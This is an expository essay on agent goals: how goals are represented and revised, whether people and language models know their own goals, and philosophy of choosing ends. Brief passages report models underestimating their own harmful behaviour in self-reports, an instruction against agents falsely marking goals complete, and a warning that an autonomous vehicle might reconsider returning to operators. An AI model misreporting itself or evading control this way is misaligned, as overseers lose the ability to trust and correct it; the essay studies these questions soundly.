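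Without the added rule for dropping, the agent would keep this goal forever, because GOAL's default is *blind commitment*, under which an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved it. Without the adopting rule's exception for out-of-print books, the agent could adopt the goal again immediately after dropping it and repeat this cycle indefinitely.

The shopping agent's rules include a condition on the agent's own goals, G(*bought*(*book*)), whereas the rat that stops pressing for sucrose needs no premise about what it wants. This self-reference is limited, because the agent has only one goal base and cannot mistake anyone else's goals for its own. The agent can still use the fact that it has a goal in deciding what to do, which neither the thermostat nor the maze network can.

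### Changing goals when the world surprises the agent

Blind commitment suits a world in which little changes. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, argue that an agent in an unpredictable environment needs to check regularly whether its current goals are still the best ones to pursue. ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, the three components of a long-established design for software agents.)

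Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, proposed a cycle for revising goals and built an agent, ARTUE, that uses it. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, described the steps and gave examples from the same simulation, in which an agent might command a ship carrying cargo.

1. *Expectation.* A planner takes the current goal, delivering the cargo, and produces a series of actions along with a prediction of the state after each one.
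2. *Mismatch.* The agent compares each prediction with what it observes. It notices signs of a storm that it did not predict.
3. *Explanation.* The agent forms a hypothesis about the cause, in this case an approaching storm.
4. *New goal.* The agent generates a goal in response, which is to get the ship to shelter.
5. *Choice among goals.* The agent adds the new goal to those already waiting and picks one to give to the planner. It shelters first and delivers the cargo after the storm.

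A thermostat also compares an expected value with an actual one, but it can respond to a difference only by heating or cooling, while a system using this cycle can replace its target.

*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) reports tests of the cycle on a small underwater vehicle. Such vehicles can be out of contact with their operators for weeks, so they may have to handle surprises alone. The researchers gave this one three goals: to reach a starting point, survey an area as if looking for mines, and return. They also simulated a surface vessel crossing the area. The vehicle was supposed to carry on if the vessel made only engine noise, but retreat to a safe point if the vessel also sent out sonar pings, which the researchers treated as a sign that it was hunting the vehicle.

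In both cases the vehicle detected a mismatch because it had expected no noise. It attributed engine noise alone to another vessel within range and formed no new goal. It attributed pings to a hostile vessel, gave the retreat a high priority and left the survey. Once the pings stopped, it went back and finished. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay, where the vehicle was real but the vessel was simulated.

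The results show that the cycle can run on a small onboard computer and produce sensible behaviour, but not that the behaviour requires the cycle, since a vehicle with a single instruction to flee from pings could have followed much the same routes. Aha's air-combat agent provides better evidence that the components are useful. The agent, which controlled teams of four simulated aircraft, won 127 and lost 50 of 200 battles against a version of itself with simplified components. It also significantly outperformed versions with only one simplified component, including one with a simpler goal manager.

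The vehicle's explanation involves real inference, from a sound to a hostile vessel that it cannot see. It then simply applies a rule that sets the goal of retreating when there is a hostile vessel. The rule exists because a captured or sunken vehicle is useless, but the vehicle does not represent this reason, much as a bird that feigns a broken wing does not represent the reason for its display.

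### Same goal, different wording

When a system stores goals as descriptions, the choice of description matters. Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics the distinction between a goal's form (its syntax) and its meaning (its semantics). In the account they develop in most detail, a goal's meaning is its ranking of possible policies from better to worse. Two goals with different forms have the same meaning if they rank policies the same way.

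For example, a person who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. Both goals lead to roughly the same behaviour, but the second may be easier to plan from, because the person can start by thinking of a single dish rather than all the restaurants to avoid.

The difference can also matter for revision. GOAL treats logically equivalent sentences as the same goal, but "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are not equivalent. They favour similar behaviour only because of how people get their meals. An agent that stored both and dropped "cook at home more" would keep "eat out less", and might go on behaving as before. An observer could not tell from the agent's behaviour which of the two it had stored.

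A language for goals also limits which goals an agent can have. An example illustrates the theorem mentioned earlier, that some divisions between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour cannot be expressed by any reward based only on the latest state. Suppose a runner crosses a river on her way out and again on her way home, each time by either the north or the south bridge. She wants to run a loop, which means coming home over the bridge she did not use on the way out. Her rewards can depend on where she is and which way she is heading, but not on where she has been. Let *out*(N) be the reward for crossing the north bridge on the way out, *back*(S) the reward for crossing the south bridge on the way home, and so on. The rest of the route earns the same reward whatever she does.

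For both loops to beat both routes that use one bridge twice, the rewards must satisfy

*out*(N) + *back*(S) > *out*(N) + *back*(N), and

*out*(S) + *back*(N) > *out*(S) + *back*(S).

The first line requires *back*(S) to be larger than *back*(N), and the second requires the reverse. No numbers satisfy both, so no reward function of this kind can express her goal, even though the goal can be stated in one short sentence. If the state also records which bridge she crossed first, the reward for the second crossing can depend on that, which solves the problem.

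Abel and Ho also describe a more general result, that rewards can represent a preference only if it satisfies the four axioms of standard utility theory and a fifth that constrains how it treats the timing of rewards. They list other goal languages, including logics with terms such as "until", that can express some goals simple rewards cannot. Simple rewards are still sometimes better, because they allow very efficient planning methods. But however well an agent reasons, if it chooses new goals from within a language, it cannot choose one that the language cannot express.

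### Games as programs

Davidson, Todd and colleagues studied goals people make up for themselves in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024). They placed participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated the resulting 98 games by hand into short programs. Each program takes a record of someone's play and returns a score. Because it processes the whole record, it can express goals that depend on the order of events. In one game, the player has to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

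The five most common structures in the programs, such as an agent holding an object, account for almost half of all occurrences. Half of the 126 different structures appear only once. People therefore seem to make new goals largely by recombining familiar pieces, occasionally adding one of their own.

The researchers then built a system that invents games. It rates each candidate game *g* with a fitness score,

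*f*(*g*) = *θ* · *φ*(*g*),

where *φ*(*g*) is a list of 89 features of the game and *θ* is a list of weights. The system learned the weights by comparing the human games with versions that the researchers had randomly damaged. It then altered and recombined games repeatedly and kept the highest-scoring one of each type.

A hundred people rated a selection of games without knowing which were made by people and which by the system. They rated the system's games about as highly as the human games on all seven measures, including fun and creativity, when the system's games were of the same type as a human game. They found the system's games of new types harder to understand and less fun than human games. Some of the system's games also had pointless features, such as a rule that multiplied the number of successes by 0.4.

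This is strong evidence that a program can capture the structure of a playful goal, but weaker evidence about having goals, because the system invents games without playing them. It rates goals by their resemblance to ones people invent, and the weights that define this rating stay the same throughout the search.

### Goals written as sentences

A language-model agent usually receives its goal as a sentence in its instructions, such as "Find out why these tests fail and fix the code." Software around the model stores the text, shows it to the model with a record of events so far, and carries out the actions the model writes. English can express the runner's loop as easily as a destination. But unlike a program, a sentence does not assign a score to every outcome, so the model has to interpret it.

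Some developers also write out rules for managing such goals. One example is *autogoal*, a file of instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which is stored in the udecode/plate code repository and listed on the website Tessl. The file is meant to turn a vague request to "keep going" into a lasting goal with a measurable outcome, and it forbids the agent to mark a goal complete merely in order to stop. The model has to judge whether the evidence that it has achieved a goal is good enough, whereas GOAL uses a logical test.

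A system can store a goal without the goal affecting what it does. A GOAL agent's rules refer to its goal base, so the programmer can see how a goal influences behaviour. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) notes that some designs would let a system understand its behaviour in terms of goals that do not shape that behaviour. The same could be true of a language model and a goal written in its instructions. Whether agents keep to a goal given as text is an empirical question.

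In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older designs for minds and agents with eight families of software for running language-model agents and 42 more specialised systems. In the older BDI designs, an agent keeps an intention until some definite condition makes it reconsider, so it neither drifts away from its goal nor replans endlessly. Recording an intention is easier than combining this persistence and reconsideration with real control over the agent's methods, which is one of five combinations that Fan and Lan did not find fully realised in current systems.

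### Goals generated from values

Some agents of 2026 choose what to do without receiving a task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built one called ValuePlanner, which lives in a simulated home. The researchers give it weights for seven values, including achievement, hedonism, physical security and "stewardship", which means looking after the home. Its objective is to maximise

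Σ *w* · Δ*V*,

where Δ*V* lists how much each action advances each value, *w* lists the weights, and the sum runs over all its actions.

One language model proposes subgoals, such as a cup filled with liquid, and another criticises them. A conventional planner then searches for actions that would achieve each subgoal. If the planner can prove that no such actions exist, the agent has to correct the subgoal. An agent's condition and values also affected what it did. An agent with a strong preference for achievement slept first if it began the day exhausted, and agents that started in the same condition behaved differently if one valued pleasure and the other valued stewardship.

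ValuePlanner averaged 17.1 for value gained across ten combinations of personality and starting condition, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other designs. It also performed a wider range of actions. A language model assigned the value scores, but people who compared pairs of runs tended to agree with it. Removing the critic lowered the score to 12.4, so criticising subgoals before acting on them appears to help. The agent scored slightly higher, at 18.3, when it did not review its remaining subgoals after each success, but scores varied so much that this difference means little.

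ValuePlanner can choose one subgoal over another and explain the choice in terms of its values. But every subgoal is instrumental to those values, and their weights stay as the researchers set them. The agent has no procedure for checking whether the weight on tidiness, for example, is too high.

### Who can change the rule

All these systems can change some of their goals, but something other than those goals determines when they do. In GOAL, the agent's rules and blind commitment determine this. *Adopt* and *drop* change only the goal base, and the language's definition keeps the rules fixed while the agent runs. The shopping agent can conclude that it should drop a book that is out of print, but it cannot conclude that being out of print is a poor reason to drop one, even if second-hand copies are easy to find.

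The rules are particularly easy to see in EISBot, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2010) includes some of its code. If EISBot calculates that its army is stronger than its opponent's, it forms the goals of attacking and of building a new base. EISBot won 73 per cent of 300 games against the game's built-in opponents and 37 per cent of 100 games against people. But it has no way to evaluate whether a stronger army is a good enough reason to attack.

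An agent can also learn its rules for forming goals. Experts wrote ARTUE's rules, but Powell and colleagues' version, T-ARTUE, learns them by asking an expert which goal to pursue and by receiving criticism afterwards. In tests with a program standing in for the expert, it reached 90 per cent of ARTUE's performance after five trials in one scenario and 15 in another. Without criticism, it sometimes failed catastrophically because its questions could not correct an early mistake. T-ARTUE helps change its own rules by generalising from the expert's answers, but the expert's opinion always determines which goal is correct, and T-ARTUE has no means of assessing that opinion.

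Agents with goals in plain text come closest to having access to the rules that govern their goals. The instruction not to mark a goal complete merely to stop is also text, so the model can reason about it as it does about the goal. It could generate the objection that the instruction wastes money on a hopeless task. Whether it then acts on that objection depends on dispositions acquired in training, which are not written in the instructions.

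A programmer could make any of these rules into another item the agent can edit, but the agent would then need some rule for editing it, just as a second loop could adjust the thermostat's set point only by a standard of its own. Despite this regress, an agent can revise a great deal while leaving something fixed. But its ability to edit its list of goals is little evidence of whether it can revise the goals that matter most to it, because those may not be on the list.

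Engineers often have good reason to prevent the agent from changing the rule. Aha wants agents that can sometimes object to an operator's command, but also calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". An underwater vehicle that could reconsider its reasons for retreating might also reconsider whether to come back.

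## Whether an agent can know what its own goals are

The shopping agent cannot be wrong about its goals, because its rules read the same list that drives its behaviour. People and neural networks have no such list, so the goals they believe they have can differ from the goals that steer them. They may then reason carefully about the wrong goal, like the runner who trains for admiration but believes she trains for her health.

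### Observing oneself and making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of knowing one's own mind. A person can observe herself as someone else would, using what she does and feels as evidence, or she can settle the matter by deliberating. If someone asks whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky. By making up her mind about the weather, she comes to know what she believes without needing evidence about herself. Moran calls such an answer an avowal. Applied to goals, this method means she can answer whether she wants to run the Boston Marathon by considering whether it is worth running.

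People can misread their own goals when they observe themselves. A runner who notices that she never misses a club session might conclude that she wants admiration when she wants company. Even accurate observation leaves something out. Someone who only predicts what she will want next year, as she might predict what her sister will want, has not yet asked whether to want it. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran discusses whether a person who views herself as a spectator in this way evades responsibility for her attitudes.

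Deliberation misleads a person about her own goals when her judgement does not control her motivation. A runner asks herself whether health is worth training for, decides that it is, and says that she trains for her health. She has correctly reported what she thinks is worth wanting, but she trains for some other reason.

Moran's distinction may be too sharp. Corbi (2007) argues that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between observation and deliberation takes place within deliberation, and that the detached view of oneself is marginal. On that view, when the runner notices that she skips the dull exercises, this could be part of working out what running is worth to her. Either way, she needs to discover that she is seeking admiration before she can decide whether it is worth pursuing. Most experiments on self-knowledge are about this kind of discovery.

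### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everybody said it hadn't.

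In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (Tide, for the detergent) from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

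Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by applying a general theory of what causes what. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Leaving out a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported. The readers therefore seem to have reported the same mistaken guess that an outsider would make.

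People can also fail to notice that their attitudes have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had a free choice. The writers' opinions shifted towards what they had written, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said their opinions had been the same then. Someone in this position can't endorse or reverse the change, because she doesn't know it happened.

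These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Position may have been only one of several causes, and some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. The shopper can be defended in this way. She knew that she wanted good stockings and which pair she had judged best, but she did not know why that pair had struck her as the best. So the study is good evidence that people misjudge the causes of a choice, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge its goal.

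People can also do much better than this. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of choices between options with several features, such as price and size. The importance people said they gave each feature correlated at about 0.80 with the importance their choices revealed, which is the highest figure on record.

### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including later reports of having noticed something,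 the total was no more than 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Some explanations could not have been true. A person who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted only the face the person had originally chosen, as when someone praised a smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of switched choices and real ones. A fluent and sincere explanation is therefore poor evidence that the stated reason caused the choice.

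Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications in other areas, including moral decisions.

However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they covertly detect switches they do not report. It also cites experiments in which false feedback about a choice changed people's later preferences, and even their political attitudes. If those results are right, people who wrongly believe they preferred an option can come to prefer it, which makes their belief about their current preference true.

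### Motives in stories and motives in questionnaires

Preferences for faces and jam are brief, and research on motives comes closer to lasting goals. In 1989 David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that people have two separate motivational systems. *Implicit motives* work without awareness and draw a person towards certain kinds of satisfaction. *Self-attributed motives* are part of how a person sees herself, along with her values and explicit aims.

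Psychologists measure implicit motives by showing people pictures of social situations, asking them to write a story about each, and counting themes such as mastering a challenge or making friends. They measure self-attributed motives with questionnaires. If people knew their implicit motives, the two scores should agree.

Implicit and explicit measures of people's motives hardly agree. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 167 correlations from 6,151 people and estimated an overall correlation of 0.13, which means that one measure accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation (the desire for close and friendly relationships) and 0.04 for power, which is not distinguishable from zero. They had expected the lowest figure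 for power because people may not like to admit to wanting it, so part of the disagreement between the measures of power may reflect concealment rather than ignorance.

The overall result may mean that people are mostly wrong about their motives, or that the questionnaires and the stories measure different things that both affect behaviour. The second reading is closer to McClelland's own view. Köllner and Schultheiss note that the two kinds of score predict different outcomes. On this reading, a woman who says she values achievement may be right about one of her motives and unaware of another. Some psychologists reject both readings because a few studies did find substantial correlations between stories and questionnaires.

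*Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* reanalyzed data from 309 people in the United States and Germany and found that their personal goals were associated with their self-attributed motives but had little to do with their implicit ones. People seem to set goals that suit who they believe they are. If so, careful deliberation about those goals could leave an implicit motive untouched.

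### Three explanations for an accurate self-report

Language models also describe themselves fluently, and sometimes correctly. A correct description could have several sources:

- *Privileged access.* The report depends on information inside the model that an outside observer of its behaviour does not have.
- *Self-observation.* The model reads its own earlier outputs and draws a conclusion from them, as any reader could.
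- *Repetition.* The model repeats what its training text says about AI systems, or about people, and this happens to fit.

Experimenters can rule out self-observation by asking the question in a conversation that contains none of the model's earlier behaviour. To rule out repetition, they have to give the model a disposition that no text attributes to it.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means training them further on new examples. In one case, the examples were risky choices and included no statement that the model liked risk. When the researchers later asked the models about themselves, the models tended to call themselves risk-seeking.

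Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They changed only a single layer of each network, and only very slightly. The model trained on risky choices then described itself correctly in all its answers, and the one trained to write insecure code did so in 85 per cent. In the third experiment, which involved something more like a goal, the model learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a particular word, without saying it first. When the researchers asked what it wanted the user to say, its answers fitted the word 66 per cent of the time for "ring" and 56 per cent for "spring".

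Researchers could get nearly the same results without fine-tuning, by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. This suggests that the model may describe itself correctly without examining anything. A pattern that makes it favour risky options may also make it favour the word "risky" when it describes itself. Its answer would still be more than repetition, because it would result from the model's disposition.

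### Reporting exact preferences

Plunkett and colleagues gave models preferences too detailed for one word to capture. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each option had five features, and each character preferred the option with the higher score

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the features, such as ceiling height, and *w*₁ to *w*₅ are weights that say how much the character cares about each. The researchers picked the weights at random and never showed them to the models, which saw only 50 choices per character.

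They then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using, and asked the models in separate conversations what weights they used. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense therefore explains very little of the result, and because the conversations were separate, the models could not infer the weights by looking back at their earlier choices.

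After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also got better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled, with GPT-4o improving from 0.46 to 0.71.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training the models to choose by certain weights may, as a side effect, have taught them to state those weights. The preferences are also Macbeth's, so a model that reports them accurately has represented a goal it acts on but has not clearly attributed that goal to itself.

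Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) asked in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* whether the reports and the choices have a common cause inside the network. They repeated the experiment with open models and tested one with 32 billion parameters at two points in its training. At the earlier point, its choices already matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). By the later point, the first correlation had risen only slightly, to 0.92, while the second had risen to 0.83. So for much of its training, the model acted on preferences it could not describe.

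Between those two points, the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored in an early enough layer for the machinery that produces descriptions to use it. In a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences, restricting training to the early layers made the reports considerably more accurate.

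They then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, they measured which parts of the fine-tuned network contributed to the choices and which to the reports. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. This is the best evidence that an accurate report can come from the same source as the behaviour it describes. However, it applies to narrow preferences that researchers had just trained into the models, and only the largest models gave accurate reports.

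### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed language models' internal states directly. To find a pattern of activity for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activity as it was about to discuss dust and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

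When activation patterns representing a word were injected into Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, it noticed the injection and named the word about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. It had to report noticing something before it wrote the word, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it reported no injected thoughts. The same patterns did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing.

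In another of Lindsey's experiments on intentions, the model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often claimed it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the forced answer did not have this effect.

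The result looks like choice blindness, but here the cause of the model's mistake is known. The model's claim about what it had intended depended partly on its earlier internal state, which Lindsey had altered. This is evidence against the idea that models only reread their outputs. But an intention to say one word is a very small goal, and failures outnumbered successes in the first experiment.

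Later work disputes what the models are detecting. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reproduced the detection of injected thoughts in large open models. These models could often tell that something was wrong but not what, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reproduced Lindsey's result in two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, when the models could answer only that there was or was not an injection. It also tested a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without any injection. Both models reported injections in this condition too. When "the prompt was manipulated" was added as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. The models may simply notice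 that something is odd.

Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Claude because only people at Anthropic can access its internal activity. Lindsey had found that Claude models could name an injected word while copying the sentence in front of them exactly, so they do not simply confuse injected patterns with text. But that experiment did not ask them where a strange thought had come from.

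Even perfect detection of changes to its activations would not show that a network represents its own state as such. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a signal inside the network gets too strong. The rule would depend on internal information and always be right, but it would not contain such a representation. Lindsey accepts that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of these representations.

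A model can also detect more than its answers show. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that open models denied an injection in their text even though the probabilities they gave to possible answers reflected it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which brief fine-tuning let models detect injections with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and name 71.2 per cent of concepts they had not trained on. It is hard to say whether the training revealed an existing ability or created a new one.

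### Does a model know itself better than others know it?

A direct test of privileged access is to compare a model with an equally well-informed outsider. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first from the same data. If the data were the only source of knowledge, the two should have done equally well, but the first model did better. It may have done so by working out its answer and then describing it. That would count as privileged access, but to the model's future behaviour rather than its goals.

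Later comparisons have had conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of similar size on data about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger model sometimes predicted a weaker one better than the weaker one predicted itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) found that models judged their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they judged other models' temperature. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those other models were stronger. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged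 access is possible for some tasks but not reliable.

People who want to know a model's goals usually care about broad tendencies, such as whether it will lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such tendencies with nine sets of evaluations, one of which measured how often a model would abandon a correct answer if the user objected. Models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 estimated how often they would behave in a given way under various conditions, and the researchers compared these estimates with what the models did.

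The estimates had almost no correlation with the models' behaviour, averaging 0.04. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But when the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted it better, at 0.35. Like the readers of *Rabbit, Run*, the models seem to have relied on a general theory, even though in some of the evaluations most of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model.

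The one consistent difference when a model was asked about itself was that its estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than when the same question was about AI agents in general. A model that answered "Would you give in?" by considering whether giving in is right would produce this bias, much as the runner avows the motive she approves of. A model that repeated what it had read about well-behaved assistants would produce it too, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

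These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues. Because the weights were random, a model could not work them out from a general theory, so any accuracy had to come from what it had learned. Blandfort and Pawar asked about dispositions that nobody had trained into the models as a compact set of preferences. These dispositions may be stored where the models cannot describe them, like the preferences of Atkinson and colleagues' model early in its training. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it with the same methods.

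An agent without privileged access to its own goals could still study its past behavior. Blandfort and Pawar gave models data on how they had behaved under other conditions, which raised the correlation to 0.19. A different model given the same data reached 0.28. This suggests that these models can learn about themselves from their behavior, but no better than an outside observer can.

Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour. It also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave. An agent that learns about its dispositions this way may change them before considering whether they ought to change.

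## By what standard an agent could judge its own goals

An agent that knows its goals can ask whether to keep them. It can judge an instrumental goal by how well that goal serves another, but it has no obvious test of this kind for a final goal.

In *Choosing Ends*, which revises an argument he first published in 1994, Schmidtz (2008) describes Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She settles on surgery, goes to medical school, and pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz imagines her growing into the work if all goes well. Suppose instead that in her fourth year she is good at surgery but bored in the operating theatre, and she looks forward all week to the evening when she tutors first-year students in anatomy. She wonders whether to give up surgery and become a teacher.

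### The regress

To judge surgery as a goal, Kate needs a criterion *C*, such as how useful the work is to other people. If she does not care about *C*, it is unclear why a low score on *C* should give her a reason to stop pursuing surgery. If she does, then *C* looks like another of her goals, and she can ask whether usefulness is worth caring about. To answer that, she needs a further criterion *C*′, and she can ask the same question about *C*′.

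The series of criteria can go three ways, none of them attractive. It may continue forever, so that Kate never reaches a verdict. It may stop at a criterion she accepts without justification. Or it may return to a criterion she has already used, so that her goals justify one another in a circle.

Some philosophers look for a non-arbitrary point at which the justification of goals can stop, and some defend circular justification. Others deny that the standard must be something the agent already cares about. Two much older views imply that Kate cannot deliberate about her final goals.

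### Aristotle and Hume on the limits of reasoning

Aristotle wrote in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, "We deliberate not about ends but about how to achieve ends." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and work backwards, as a geometer analyses a construction, until they reach something they can do now. This avoids the regress, but it doesn't answer Kate's question, which is whether to aim at healing.

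Many scholars think Aristotle did not mean to rule out deliberation about ends. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, sets out their reading before rejecting it. The Greek phrase often translated as "means" is literally "things towards ends", and these scholars take it to include decisions about what counts as the end. They add that Aristotle was describing a single piece of deliberation. A doctor treating a patient takes healing for granted, but may earlier have deliberated about whether to become a doctor.

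Cammack replies that if "things towards ends" includes what counts as the end, the distinction Aristotle repeatedly draws between the two disappears. When Aristotle investigates happiness, he uses verbs meaning "consider", "examine" and "define", never the verb for "deliberate". Cammack concludes that Aristotelian deliberation covers only practical matters within our power, and that nature sets our ultimate ends. We can still reason about those ends in other ways. Cammack also notes that Aristotle regarded most ends as means from the agent's point of view, which leaves much to deliberate about. On this reading, Kate can deliberate about whether surgery belongs in a flourishing life, but not about whether to flourish.

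Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason can never resist a passion. Reasoning, he argues, discovers either relations between ideas or causes and effects, and neither discovery moves a person who is indifferent to the things concerned. Only an impulse can oppose another impulse, and reason produces none of its own. He allows that we call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that will not work. Even in these cases, he says, the fault strictly speaking lies in the belief.

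Hume's limit still allows some changes. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon because she imagined that surgeons spend their days talking to patients, learning the truth could end the desire, much as Hume's longing for a fruit ceases when someone convinces him that it tastes bad. But if she has her facts right, she cannot rule out either career by reason alone. If she feels that she has coolly judged teaching to be more worthwhile, Hume would answer that people often mistake a calm passion for reason, because neither disturbs the mind much.

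Hume's followers have tried to allow more criticism of desires than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, some Humeans judge each desire by its effect on the person's other desires, so Kate might give up surgery because it frustrates several things she wants more. Others "launder" desires first, counting only those that would survive accurate information and calm thought. *Hume and practical reason* offers a less strict reading of Hume himself, in which practical reason includes putting character traits and moral values into words and evaluating them with other people. On that reading, Kate would settle her question partly by talking to people who know her.

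Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, reads Hume as more radical than his followers because he denies that there is any practical reasoning, even about means. Suppose someone wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, and has no desire to fetch it. On this reading, that person is making no mistake, although people are built so that they usually would want to fetch it.

This reading shows a problem with the common view that we can use reason to choose our means but not our ends. The rule that we should take the necessary means to our ends is itself a standard that is supposed to apply whether or not we want to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who rejects all such standards on principle should reject this one too. Anyone who keeps it has accepted one standard that is not a desire, and needs a special argument for accepting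 no others.

The rule about means can also bear on whether an agent should keep a goal. If Kate intends to be a surgeon but cannot bring herself to apply for surgical training, she is inconsistent. On a widely discussed version of the rule, she can become consistent either by applying or by giving up her intention to be a surgeon. The rule requires one of these changes but does not determine which.

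### Wanting to want

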